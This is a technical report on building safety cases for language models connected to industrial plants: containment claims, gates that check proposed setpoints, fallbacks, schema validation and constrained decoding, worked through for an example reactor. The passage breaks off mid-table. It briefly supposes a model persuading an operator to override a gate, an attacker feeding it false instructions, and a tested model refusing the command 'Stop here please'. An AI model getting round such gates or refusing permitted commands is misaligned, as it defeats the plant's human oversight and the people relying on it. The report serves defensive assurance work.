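# Safety cases for language-model components in industrial automation: what evidence can and cannot support a containment claim

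## Safety cases, industrial control systems and the containment claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear sites and offshore platforms write them, as do makers of military aircraft. Suppliers of industrial equipment have now begun to connect language models to the systems that run refineries, chemical reactors and paper mills. A language model is a program trained on large bodies of text that answers in text or code. It can produce almost any output, and nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will go wrong. Engineers who want to use one near a plant can try to defend a containment claim, which is the claim that something else keeps the plant within safe limits whatever the model outputs. Whether this claim holds depends on equipment and assumptions outside the model,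 and different kinds of evidence are relevant to different parts of it.

### Where safety cases came from

A 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale, in north-west England, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Parliament consolidated the early legislation in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction in the UK nuclear industry to 1965, and Risktec's *Regulatory reform* traces the concept to the Act. Today the duty to produce a safety case is a condition of each site licence. Condition 23, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) summarises it, requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and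 condition 15 requires it to arrange for periodic review.

Safety cases suit regulation in which the state sets a goal and whoever creates the risk chooses the means and must argue that those means are good enough. Offshore installations came under safety case regulations in 1992. Healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars with machine-learned components followed. Feakins and colleagues stress that in all these fields the safety case is meant to be maintained from early design to decommissioning.

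A safety case can also look complete and be wrong. On 2 September 2006, the RAF's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, and all 14 service personnel on board died. Leaking fuel had met an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that it had missed the danger. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that confirm without scrutiny a conclusion everybody already holds.

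### Claims, evidence and the notation for them

In a simple example, an engineer claims that the temperature in a stirred reactor, where a chemical reaction gives off heat, stays below its limit. The argument is that the cooling valve opens soon enough whenever the temperature rises, and that with the valve open the vessel loses heat faster than the reaction supplies it. The evidence is a valve test record and a heat-balance calculation. The engineer also assumes that the temperature sensor reads correctly to within a stated error. A colleague then points out that the workshop tested a new valve, while the one on the reactor has two years of deposits in it. Her objection is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. The engineer must now either test the fouled valve or weaken the claim.

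Real safety cases contain many such steps, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. A common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines the symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short description of how the lower goals support the one above. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence such as a fault tree. Ovals marked A hold assumptions, ovals marked J hold justifications, and a separate box gives context, such as the list of hazards the argument covers. Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it,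 and arrows with hollow heads connect it to its context and assumptions. A hollow diamond under a goal marks an argument that the author has left undeveloped. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

The rule about assumptions matters a good deal for containment. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, so an error near the top affects much of the argument. One illustration in the standard shows a strategy that appeals to the elimination of all hazards, with the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified" in an oval beside it. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that assumption, even though the diagram looks finished.

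A solution in GSN is an item of evidence, such as a test report. The report records what happened in the test, and somebody has to write down the claim it supports and defend the step from one to the other. Feakins and colleagues object that a published safety case template for advanced AI models attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument between them. GSN permits a direct link from goal to evidence, and the link is harmless for a small claim such as "the valve opened within two seconds in this test", but the cyberattack claim is too broad for any single body of results to settle.

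The Safety-Critical Systems Club is explicit that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts and does not guarantee that its claims are true. The notation makes the argument easier to criticize. Version 3 added symbols for challenges, so a reviewer can draw a defeater into the diagram next to the claim it challenges.

### The layers of a plant

The lowest layer of any plant consists of field devices, which are sensors that measure temperature, pressure and flow, and actuators such as valves, pumps and motors. The next layer consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read the sensors and drive the actuators. PLCs and similar controllers make up the basic process control system, the ordinary control layer that keeps the process at its setpoints, the target values for each quantity. In the example reactor, this layer automatically and repeatedly compares the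 measured temperature with the setpoint and adjusts the cooling valve to match.

The supervisory systems sit above the controllers. The main ones, according to TechTarget's overview of industrial AI, are SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, through which operators watch and control the process; manufacturing execution systems, which help carry out production work; and historians, which record process data over time. An operator or an optimising program changes setpoints from this level, and the controllers below carry out the change.

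The safety instrumented system is separate from this stack. It ideally has its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers, and its one task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. On the reactor, it would shut off the feed and fully open the cooling, whatever the current setpoint. Engineers specify how reliable each safety function must be with a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands. The separation strengthens a safety argument because a fault in the control layer then leaves the protection against that fault intact. Any shared sensor, valve or network connection weakens that argument.

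### Three jobs for a language model

In this arrangement, a language model can advise operators, propose setpoints as a supervisor, or write control code. These roles differ in what the model's output passes through before it affects the plant.

An adviser writes for a person, who decides what to do. Honeywell released one such product, the Experion Operations Assistant, in April 2026 after pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. It uses language models to analyse site data and warn operators of trouble ahead (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, 2026). At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the assistant forecast five potential events on a delayed coking unit, on average 12 minutes before the alarms (BIC Magazine, *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*). Five is a small number, and the result concerns the assistant's usefulness; it doesn't show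 what happens when the advice is wrong. Emerson (2026) announced on 1 December that its AspenTech AVA platform, also based on language models, can now guide engineers through process simulations and help planners draw up refinery plans, though these users have less direct control of the plant than a console operator.

The supervisor's output goes to the control system, with or without a person's approval. In October 2026 Schneider Electric (2026) announced "Industrial AI Agents at the Edge" with the chip maker NVIDIA, whose contribution includes its Nemotron open models, and the computer maker HPE. The energy agents are meant to recommend or implement adjustments and then verify the result, and the monitoring agents to recommend or initiate corrective actions. The difference between recommending and implementing matters greatly in a safety argument, because only recommending leaves a person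 between the model and the plant. The announcement also cites CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer that has spent three years using a system that monitors the health of control equipment in production. The agents are a "future introduction" there, and CMPC's manager speaks of keeping people in control of critical decisions.

Learned systems already influence live processes, but the best documented ones are not language models, and the three examples here provide no track record for a language model in the supervisor's job. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa has commissioned agents that learned to control an acid gas removal unit through reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them one subsection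 at a time, and left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact. Evonik, a German chemical company, runs models in Marl and Antwerp that combine machine learning with equations for the process. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that operators review each recommendation before adjusting anything, and that automatic transfer to the control system is still in development. The petrochemical company Borouge completed a proof of concept for autonomous operations with Honeywell in a live production environment, but does not say what kind of model it used (Borouge, 2026).

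A model that writes control code may have finished its work long before any harm occurs, because the program goes on running in a PLC without it. On 21 October, Rockwell Automation (2026) introduced FactoryTalk Conductor, a platform on which engineers start tasks in ordinary language and AI agents coordinate the design, simulation and testing tools needed to complete them. One of those tools is Studio 5000 Logix Designer, in which engineers program Rockwell's controllers. The company previewed the platform at its trade fair in Boston and expects to sell it from the first quarter of 2027. iProUP, reporting from the fair, writes that agents are meant to propose changes to controller programs, which are tested on digital twins (simulations of the plant) and reviewed by engineers before they authorise them. Rockwell Automation (2026) likewise wrote a day after the launch that engineers remain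 responsible for validation and critical decisions. These accounts describe the workflow but don't establish how much an engineer catches in such a review.

As of late 2026, therefore, advisers are in use, but supervisors and a code-writing platform exist mostly as announcements. TechTarget similarly concludes that industrial agents in general coordinate work more than they control equipment, and that their production use remains limited. A supplier or plant owner who wants to go beyond advisory use will need a safety argument that does not depend on the model being right.

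### What containment claims

The containment claim has a form precise enough to write down. Let S be the set of safe plant states, for instance all those in which the reactor's temperature and pressure are below their limits. Let C be the operating context, the set of states in which the plant may be when the model starts to act; it might include steady running and exclude start-up. Let M contain every sequence of outputs that the model could produce. Sequences are needed because a model that proposes a setpoint every minute can do harm through a run of proposals, none of which would be harmful alone. Write x(t) for the state of the plant at time t, when it began in state x₀ and the model produced the sequence m. The claim is then:

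If assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ hold, then for every m in M, every x₀ in C and every t ≥ 0, x(t) is in S.

Because the claim holds for "every m", it covers the outputs of a model that has misread a sensor log, of a model that an attacker has fed with false instructions, and of a different model that the vendor installed overnight. Figures for the model's accuracy are therefore irrelevant to the claim, which is a large part of its appeal. The claim depends instead on assumptions, which might be that the sensors read within a given error, that the model has no route to the plant except through a check, that disturbances such as a loss of cooling water stay within bounds, and that the safety instrumented system works when needed. Equipment fails at random, so a realistic version of the claim replaces "always" with a tolerable rate of failure.

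A containment claim also does not cover whether the model is useful. A model that causes a safe shutdown every morning satisfies the claim, but the plant owner will soon switch it off.

People who call a model contained may mean any of three things. The interface claim is the weakest: only well-formed messages leave the model's interface. A well-formed message might have to name an existing setpoint and give a number in the right unit and within a fixed range. The command claim is that, for every output of the model and every current state x, only commands from an approved set U(x) reach the controllers. A gate (a non-learned check that admits, blocks or replaces each proposal) is normally meant to enforce this. The plant claim is the formula above, which concerns temperatures and pressures in the vessel itself.

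Proving the interface claim does not prove the command claim. Suppose the permitted range covers every temperature setpoint that the reactor needs over a whole batch. A setpoint near the top may be right late in the batch, when little reactant remains, but dangerous early on, when there is enough unreacted material for the reaction to run away. The message is well formed both times because the format stays fixed while U(x) changes with the state, so a check that ignores the state cannot replace one that depends on it. An engineer could narrow the format until every well-formed message is safe in every state, but the model could then propose very little.

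Showing that the plant stays within its limits takes more than a correct gate. The gate acts on the measured state, and the measurement may be wrong. U(x) may be based on a heat balance for a clean vessel. The valve may stick. Even without these problems, the argument needs the further premise that, from every state the plant can reach in operation, each approved command keeps the plant within its limits while it takes effect and leaves it in a recoverable state, meaning one from which a fallback action will keep it within those limits. Because this premise concerns heat, flow and valves, the evidence for it has to come from plant models and measurements. A formal proof of the gate's software does not support it.

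Safe operation of the plant is also weak evidence that the gate works. A reactor may stay within its limits for a year because the safety instrumented system tripped it each time the gate let a bad command through. The plant claim would then hold all year even though the command claim had been false since the first trip.

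## How a containment argument is built

An engineer can defend a learned component with a performance argument, which holds that the component does its job well enough, or with a containment argument. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls these the "trustworthiness" and "dependability" perspectives. The dependability perspective puts as little trust as possible in the AI and guards it with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional enough for engineers to assure to a high standard.

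### Arguing from performance

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a performance argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a detector that finds stop signs in a car's camera images. Each of the six stages of AMLAS has a safety case pattern, a reusable argument template that engineers fill in with the claims and evidence for their own system.

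In the first stage, scoping, engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out what the detector has to contribute. A missed sign could cause a collision, so the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres. The figure can be lower than 100% because the car gets many frames of each sign. False detections, which could make the car brake in front of other traffic, must stay below 1% per frame. The pattern assumes at this point that the safety engineers have identified the right requirements, and they have to justify that assumption in the safety case for the whole car.

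In the second stage, the engineers turn these requirements into targets a developer can train and test against. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that accounts for missed, false and misplaced signs. It must also keep that score across listed grades of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. The third stage concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany and too few show heavy rain, so the team removes signs that don't occur on British roads and adds synthetic rain.

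In the fourth stage, developers train candidate models, log the reasons for each choice and select one. This stage can change the system's behaviour considerably. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made such a change in 3%. The team changed the model's inputs and penalised these jumps in training, which reduced the figure to 8%.

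In the fifth stage, verification, the team needs data that the developers have not used, with extra weight on difficult but realistic cases. In the stop-sign example, testers add fog until the score drops below 0.90. They may also prove mathematically that small changes to an image leave the result unchanged, but such proofs do not yet scale to many networks used in industry. In the last stage, deployment, engineers check that the model still meets its requirements on the car's own hardware, keep a log of the assumptions this depends on, and monitor the model in use.

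A performance argument must therefore establish that the requirements are right, that the data resemble real operation and that the measured failure rate will persist. The surrounding system must still tolerate that failure rate. In the sepsis system, by contrast, a containment gate that refused every dose change above the threshold would have blocked every sudden change, whatever the model had learned. The hospital would then have had to show that refusing the change was safe for the patient.

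### Why designers contain language models instead

Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and not for large language models. Its stages also assume that the developer controls the data and the training. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned part of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence in the full AMLAS process. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang produced 16 items for the component of a self-driving system that predicts where other road users will move. The system already existed, so they carried out only the scoping, requirements and deployment stages and left out data, training and verification. They also lacked the driving data needed to analyse the effect of later changes. A plant owner who rents a language model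 is in a worse position, because Baidu Apollo is at least open source.

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion for cars in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They write that runtime monitoring and the choice of model matter more because deployers have no say over data or training. The team tested 30 spoken commands with each of four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns speech into vehicle commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please", and with Gemini 3 Flash Preview one command took 105 seconds from speech to action. All four models now have newer successors, and the team does not claim to know how often such failures occur. Still, a containment argument has to include refusals and long delays among the model's possible outputs.

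The low failure rates that safety engineers want are another obstacle. A model that proposes an action every five minutes makes about 105,000 proposals a year, so if one in 10,000 were dangerous, the plant would face roughly ten dangerous proposals a year. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how a critical component works inside. Nobody understands a large language model that well. Their position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), objects that assurance work has been drifting from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", when it should move the other way.

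Containment is an old idea. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes monitors that check a learned component for anomalies, and notes that aircraft, railways and nuclear plants commonly use such monitors because they limit how much of a system must be highly trusted. In Simplex, a closely related design from control engineering, a verified controller takes over from an unverified one. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, also covers this kind of supervision.

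The approach works less well in a self-driving car, where the guard has to know where the other cars are. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may need AI of its own to find out, and they conclude that both perspectives are necessary. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) distinguishes monitors that have a clear safety specification, which can raise an alarm when the system violates it, from monitors that have only sample data, which must predict whether the current input is safe. The approach works better in process plants because their limits are mostly on temperatures, pressures and flows, which ordinary instruments measure. Some important quantities, such as the amount of unreacted material in a vessel, are harder to measure, so the guard has to rely on an estimate.

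### The BIG argument

Whether a plant should use a model depends on more than containment. The York BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) covers the rest of the system and the people around it. Habli and colleagues divide it into linked modules. The ethics module addresses the balance of benefits, harms and human autonomy, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The system module covers hazards, redundancy, monitoring and human oversight, inside and outside the defined operating context. Beneath it are two kinds of module for models. One is for single-purpose models and takes its content from AMLAS. The other is for general-purpose models and covers their capabilities, guardrails and adversarial test results.

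A containment argument belongs mostly in the system module, and it reduces the demands on the modules below. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose learned stabiliser might command a violent change of direction. A monitor that limits the stabiliser's outputs reduces that component's contribution to collision risk and may allow weaker claims about the model. Hawkins and colleagues had already made a similar allowance in AMLAS for redundancy from components that do not use machine learning.

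The system module also has to cover departures from the operating context, which a containment claim for steady running leaves out. The ethics module has to address the possibility that a plant satisfies its containment claim while its neighbours bear the risk and get none of the benefit. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and they call for case studies on real AI systems. The BIG argument organises the reasoning, but each module still needs its own evidence.

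### Six sub-claims

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a containment design for process plants. After a fault, the language model proposes a recovery action, and software parses the proposal into a fixed structure. A validator (a gate, in this report's terms) then checks it against rules or a simulation. If the validator rejects the proposal, the model receives the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of times, after which an engineered fallback takes over. The tutorial reports no performance figures. According to the tutorial, earlier work on language models in control has seldom checked proposals against plant dynamics, which means many demonstrations have lacked an essential part of the design.

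The argument for a design of this type breaks down into six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence usually offered | Assumption under it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages are well formed | A message schema; tests with malformed, missing and late output | The receiving software reads each field as the schema's author meant it |
| The gate admits only acceptable actions | Proofs or tests of the gate's code; simulations of the actions it admits | The plant model and the measurements match the plant |
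| All influence passes through the gate | Network diagrams, lists of permissions, penetration tests | Nobody has overlooked a route, including one through a person |
| The fallback is safe | Simulations and plant trials from many starting states | The fallback can start whenever the gate needs it, and its equipment works |
| Independent protection remains effective | Reliability calculations, regular tests, analysis of shared parts | The model adds no common cause of failure and no unforeseen demands |
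| The case still holds after changes | Change records; replay of recorded scenarios | Somebody notices every change that matters |

The sub-claims about messages, the gate, influence and the fallback combine in an argument that repeats at each decision. Let S again be the set of safe states, and let R be the set of recoverable states. Suppose the plant is in R when the model proposes an action. "Acceptable" has to mean that the action keeps the plant in S until the next decision and leaves it in R. If the gate admits the action, the plant therefore stays safe and is recoverable at the next decision. If the gate rejects it, the fallback keeps the plant in S, and the plant stays in R because the fallback can continue. The same reasoning applies to every later decision, provided the plant started in R.

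Independent protection limits the harm if another sub-claim is false, but it plays no part in this step. The sub-claim about change lets the conclusion apply after the engineers have signed the case. The six sub-claims can be doubtful to different degrees, and how the doubts combine depends on whether they share a cause.

### The pattern filled in for a reactor

The example reactor now needs numbers, all of them illustrative. It runs at 80 °C and must stay below 90 °C, and its safety instrumented system trips at 95 °C. Every five minutes a language model proposes a feed rate between 0 and 40 kg/min. Each kilogram of feed releases 10 kJ as it reacts. Two cooling pumps together remove at most 450 kJ/min, and one alone removes at most 300 kJ/min. The contents of the vessel need 500 kJ to warm by 1 °C. If the feed reacts as soon as it enters and no other heat flows matter, then for a feed rate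 u in kg/min and a cooling rate q in kJ/min, the temperature T changes by

dT/dt = (10u − q) / 500 °C per minute.

At the highest feed rate, the reaction releases 400 kJ/min. The table below shows what happens at this rate when every working pump provides full cooling.

| Working pumps | Highest feed rate the cooling can balance | Temperature rise at 40 kg/min | Time from 80 °C to 90 °C | Time from 80 °C to 95 °C |
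|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40 kg/min (the permitted maximum) | None | – | – |
| One | 30 kg/min | 0.2 °C/min | 50 min | 75 min |
| None | 0 kg/min | 0.8 °C/min | 12.5 min | 18.75 min |

**Messages.** A well-formed message contains a time stamp and one feed rate from 0 to 40 kg/min. While both pumps work, the cooling can balance the heat produced at any rate in this range. If one pump fails, a message requesting 35 kg/min is still well formed, but the vessel heats up. The engineers could lower the maximum by a quarter, to 30 kg/min, so that the cooling would still be sufficient after the loss of one pump, though not both. The gate should treat a late or missing message as a refusal, although an answer that took 105 seconds, as in the Talk2Drive test, would still arrive within the five minutes.

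A simple gate admits a rate only if the working pumps can remove the heat, which means up to 40 kg/min with two pumps, 30 with one and 0 with none. Its code is short enough to test exhaustively or prove correct. The weak point is the pump count. If a pump's motor runs but its impeller has broken, the gate still counts two pumps and admits 40 kg/min, and the vessel passes 90 °C after 50 minutes even though the code meets its specification. The rule is also incomplete, because both pumps could fail just after a decision and the temperature could then rise by 4 °C before the next one. The reactor can absorb that rise from 80 °C but not from 87 °C, so an adequate rule must take account of the temperature as well as the pumps.

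**Influence.** The engineers must show that the model can affect the reactor only through the feed rate it sends to the gate. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for systems of AI agents, calls this the interposition assumption. If the model can also write to the cooling controller, or persuade an operator to override a refusal, a correct gate no longer protects the plant. When the assumption holds, the paper rates control over actions as a strong defence, but only for limiting how far an agent can reach. This rating is based on expert judgement. An agent can still do harm within the limit. For example, a model that switched the feed rate between 0 and 40 kg/min at every decision might ruin the product without heating the vessel past 90 °C.

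When the gate refuses a proposal, a fallback must set the feed rate. Keeping the last accepted rate can be unsafe. If that rate was 40 kg/min and a pump has since failed, the vessel reaches 90 °C in 50 minutes. Cutting the feed to zero is safer because it stops the source of heat, but this relies on the feed valve closing and on the feed already in the vessel having reacted. If 500 kg of unreacted material had built up, equal to 12.5 minutes of feed at the highest rate, it could release 5,000 kJ, enough to heat the vessel from 80 °C to 90 °C if there were no cooling.

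Designers often take this part of the argument for granted. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) covers robots and aircraft that perceive their surroundings with neural networks. It notes that existing work typically assumes either that estimation errors are bounded or that the system can always trigger a safe fallback. Its method instead adjusts normal operation so that the machine can always reach a safe recovery set. A reactor gate would do the same if it limited the feed whenever the estimated amount of unreacted material grew too large for the fallback to handle.

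**Independent protection.** The trip closes the feed at 95 °C, so it cannot support the plant claim that the reactor stays below 90 °C. With the broken impeller, the trip acts 25 minutes after the reactor reaches 90 °C. The trip supports a different claim, that the vessel does not reach a much more dangerous temperature, and the safety case should state the two claims separately. The evidence for the trip includes regular tests of its sensor, logic and valve. If the trip and the fallback close the same feed valve, both fail when that valve sticks.

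Replacing the language model should leave most of this argument intact, but engineers still have to check that the new model adds no connections and does not trigger the fallback or the trip more often. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing and logging the model version and replaying recorded fault scenarios at every update. Changes in the plant can weaken the argument more. In one case from Vyas and colleagues' simulated reactor, deposits gradually reduce the cooling until the valve is fully open and only a lower inlet flow can hold the temperature. In the example reactor, deposits that remove more than a ninth of the two-pump cooling capacity leave less than 400 kJ/min. With both pumps working, the gate would still admit 40 kg/min, although the cooling could no longer remove the resulting heat.

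## What schema tests can show

The first sub-claim in the reactor's argument is about the form of the model's messages. Engineers define that form in a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a message must contain and the values each field may hold. Many use JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data in the JSON text format. A schema for the reactor's feed message could allow four fields and no others.

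| Field | Type | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time | Any valid date and time |
| Setpoint | Text | "Reactor feed" only |
| Value | Number | 0 to 40 |
| Unit | Text | "kg/min" only |

A message with the value 30 fits this schema, but a message does not fit if its value is 41, it has no unit, or it has an extra field called "override".

### Rejecting bad messages and preventing them

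A validator is ordinary software that compares a finished message with the schema. It splits the text into fields and checks each one. If a check fails, it blocks the message and returns an error naming the field. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a validator that checks commands sent to an electron microscope. When dos Reis and Dravid told a model to tilt the specimen stage to 95°, the model sent that command, and the validator rejected it because the schema's maximum is 80°. The wording of the request made no difference, because the validator checks only the command. On the reactor, a rejected message would trigger the fallback.

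Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is still writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or a few characters) at a time, by scoring every token in its vocabulary and picking one. As *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes, before each pick, software works out which tokens a grammar derived from the schema allows next, and masks the rest so that the model cannot pick them. Suppose the model has written a 4 as the first digit of the feed rate. If the software enforces the maximum of 40, the model can add a 0 or a decimal point, or end the number, but it cannot add a 5.

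Not every supplier enforces a schema's minimum and maximum values. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* documentation lists them as supported, except on models that a customer has fine-tuned. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists them as unsupported, as does the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's helper software mostly works around this by moving the limits into the field's description, where the model can read them, and some of it then checks the reply against the original schema. Anthropic also warns that capitalization may differ from the schema, so "Reactor feed" could arrive as "Reactor Feed". OpenAI and Anthropic both caution that a refusal or a length limit can produce a reply that breaks the schema.

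The containment claim covers every output, including those that result from a fault in the vendor's decoding software. A plant owner therefore needs a validator on the plant's side of the connection, whatever the vendor promises.

Constrained decoding can also hide an error that a validator would have caught. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000", the software blocks the comma, and the model writes "890000". On the reactor, a model that uses the European decimal comma might be about to write "4,0". A validator would reject that message and the fallback would take over, but under constrained decoding the model might instead write "40", which is valid but ten times the intended rate. Evidence on how constrained decoding affects content in general is mixed. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple constraints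 made the content worse, whereas Geng and colleagues measured small improvements, of at most about four percentage points, on three reasoning tasks.

### Testing the validator and testing the model

Validator tests show whether the validator blocks invalid messages and accepts valid ones. They are the only tests needed to support the interface claim, and they can be run without a language model. Testing the model shows how often it writes valid messages.

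The public JSON Schema Test Suite pairs schemas with data that should pass and data that should fail. Its maintainers wrote it for validators, but Geng and colleagues ran it on four open-source engines for constrained decoding. They call an engine over-constrained if it blocks valid data and under-constrained if it lets invalid data through. XGrammar let invalid data through in 38 of the suite's 45 categories of schema feature, and Guidance did so in one. The tested versions date from early 2025, so these scores are out of date, but the distinction still matters for the reactor. An over-constrained validator there would block good proposals, whereas an under-constrained one would make the interface claim false.

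The reactor's schema is small enough to test thoroughly. If feed rates come in steps of 0.1 kg/min, there are 401 valid values and testers can try them all. The number of possible invalid messages is unlimited, so testers have to choose cases such as values just outside the range, a number sent as text, a missing field, or a repeated field. They should also try NaN ("not a number"), a special value that some parsers accept. A check that rejects values "below 0 or above 40" lets NaN through because both comparisons are false.

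Even a flawless validator can't show that the receiving software interprets each field as the schema's author meant it. Controllers often store rates as whole numbers of tenths, so 3 kg/min is stored as 30. If the conversion is set up wrongly, a valid 3 kg/min could become 30 kg/min. Testers can find this error only by sending messages through the whole chain and reading the setpoint back from the controller.

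Testing whether a model's output matches a schema doesn't show whether the content is correct. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave five small models 14 hand-written tasks. Without constraints, four of the models matched the schema on 11 to 13 tasks and the fifth on all 14. With constrained decoding, every model matched it every time, but the content was still sometimes wrong. One task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and it still received full marks. The email shows that valid output can be useless, though 14 tasks on small models can't establish an error rate for a larger one.

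A compliance figure should also be reported with a statement of what the software enforced. The general grammar of JSON covers only syntax, so it accepts a feed rate of 4,000 whether or not the specific schema allows that value. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that enforcing the specific schema worked better than enforcing only the general grammar, which worked better than no constraint.

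For the plant, the compliance rate mostly determines how often the fallback has to act. At about 105,000 proposals a year, a model that broke the schema 1% of the time would trigger the fallback roughly three times a day. That would be a nuisance and would make the fallback's reliability more important, but it wouldn't make the interface claim false.

### The microscope's test suite

Dos Reis and Dravid's July 2026 study reports both kinds of test. Their software, NUANCE-MCP, offers a model 30 tools for running a microscope, including ones that move the stage or take an image. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software.

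| What the tests cover | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | 22 | 22 |
| Output of the microscope simulator | 32 | 32 |
| Sending each command to the right function | 38 | 38 |
| Starting, polling and stopping long analyses | 15 | 15 |
| The link to the vendor's software | 13 | 13 |
| A language model using the tools | 15 | 12 to 15, depending on the run |

The first 120 tests involve no language model and give the same result on every run. The pass count for the last 15 varies because the model samples its output. One model, Qwen2.5, sometimes put the steps of a task in the wrong order. In a separate trial, five models each passed all 15, but dos Reis and Dravid ran it only once and warn against reading much into it.

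All 120 tests passed, but only 22 of them concern the schema, and none used a microscope. The simulator's outputs are plausible but uncalibrated. The study leaves out results on real instruments, which are reserved for a separate invention disclosure, so readers cannot judge hardware performance from it.

The study describes four layers of safety, with schema validation at the bottom, followed by hardware interlocks, operator approval, and the facility's policies and permissions. It builds only the bottom layer, which it describes as providing "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". For example, the schema allows exposures of up to 60 seconds, but a delicate specimen might not survive that long in the beam.

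A laboratory microscope is also less dangerous than a plant. A bad command to a microscope can ruin a specimen or damage an expensive machine, but a reactor contains enough chemical energy to injure people and can keep heating up long after the command. The study is a good model for organising schema tests, but it provides no evidence about a plant.

### A valid message that overheats the reactor

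Suppose the language model proposes 40 kg/min in a message that fits the schema. At that rate, the cooling system must remove 400 kJ/min of heat. It can remove 450 kJ/min with two pumps running but only 300 with one, so the vessel overheats if only one is running. The message is identical in both cases except for its time stamp, so no test of its format can distinguish them.

Let V be the set of feed rates that the schema accepts. The schema alone can guarantee the command claim only if V lies inside the approved set U(x) for every state x in the operating context. Under the simple pump rule, zero is the only rate that is approved in every state, whether two pumps, one pump or no pumps are working. A schema that was safe in every state would therefore only let the model propose stopping the feed.

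Adding a field for the number of working pumps doesn't fix the schema if the model fills in that field. JSON Schema supports conditional rules, so the schema could allow 40 kg/min only when the field contains a 2. But if the model misreads a log and writes 2 when one pump has failed, the schema will still allow 40 kg/min. The count has to come from the plant's instruments. Software that compares the proposal with live measurements is a state-dependent gate, so testing how it handles formats is no longer enough.

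### What a valid record leaves open

*ADMITBench*, a framework released by Misra, Vyas and colleagues in August 2026, evaluates language models' advice in industrial plants by checking the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. The model's answer becomes an action record, which contains the action and its parameters, the suspected fault, the evidence cited, the checks performed, the model's authority and confidence, and a way to reverse or recover from the action. Software then compares the record with a plant profile, a set of files describing the plant, its hazards and its procedures. The framework has seven tiers.

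| Tier | Question | Role |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete, and does it match the plant profile? | Hard gate |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, valid and consistent with the plant's state? | Hard gate |
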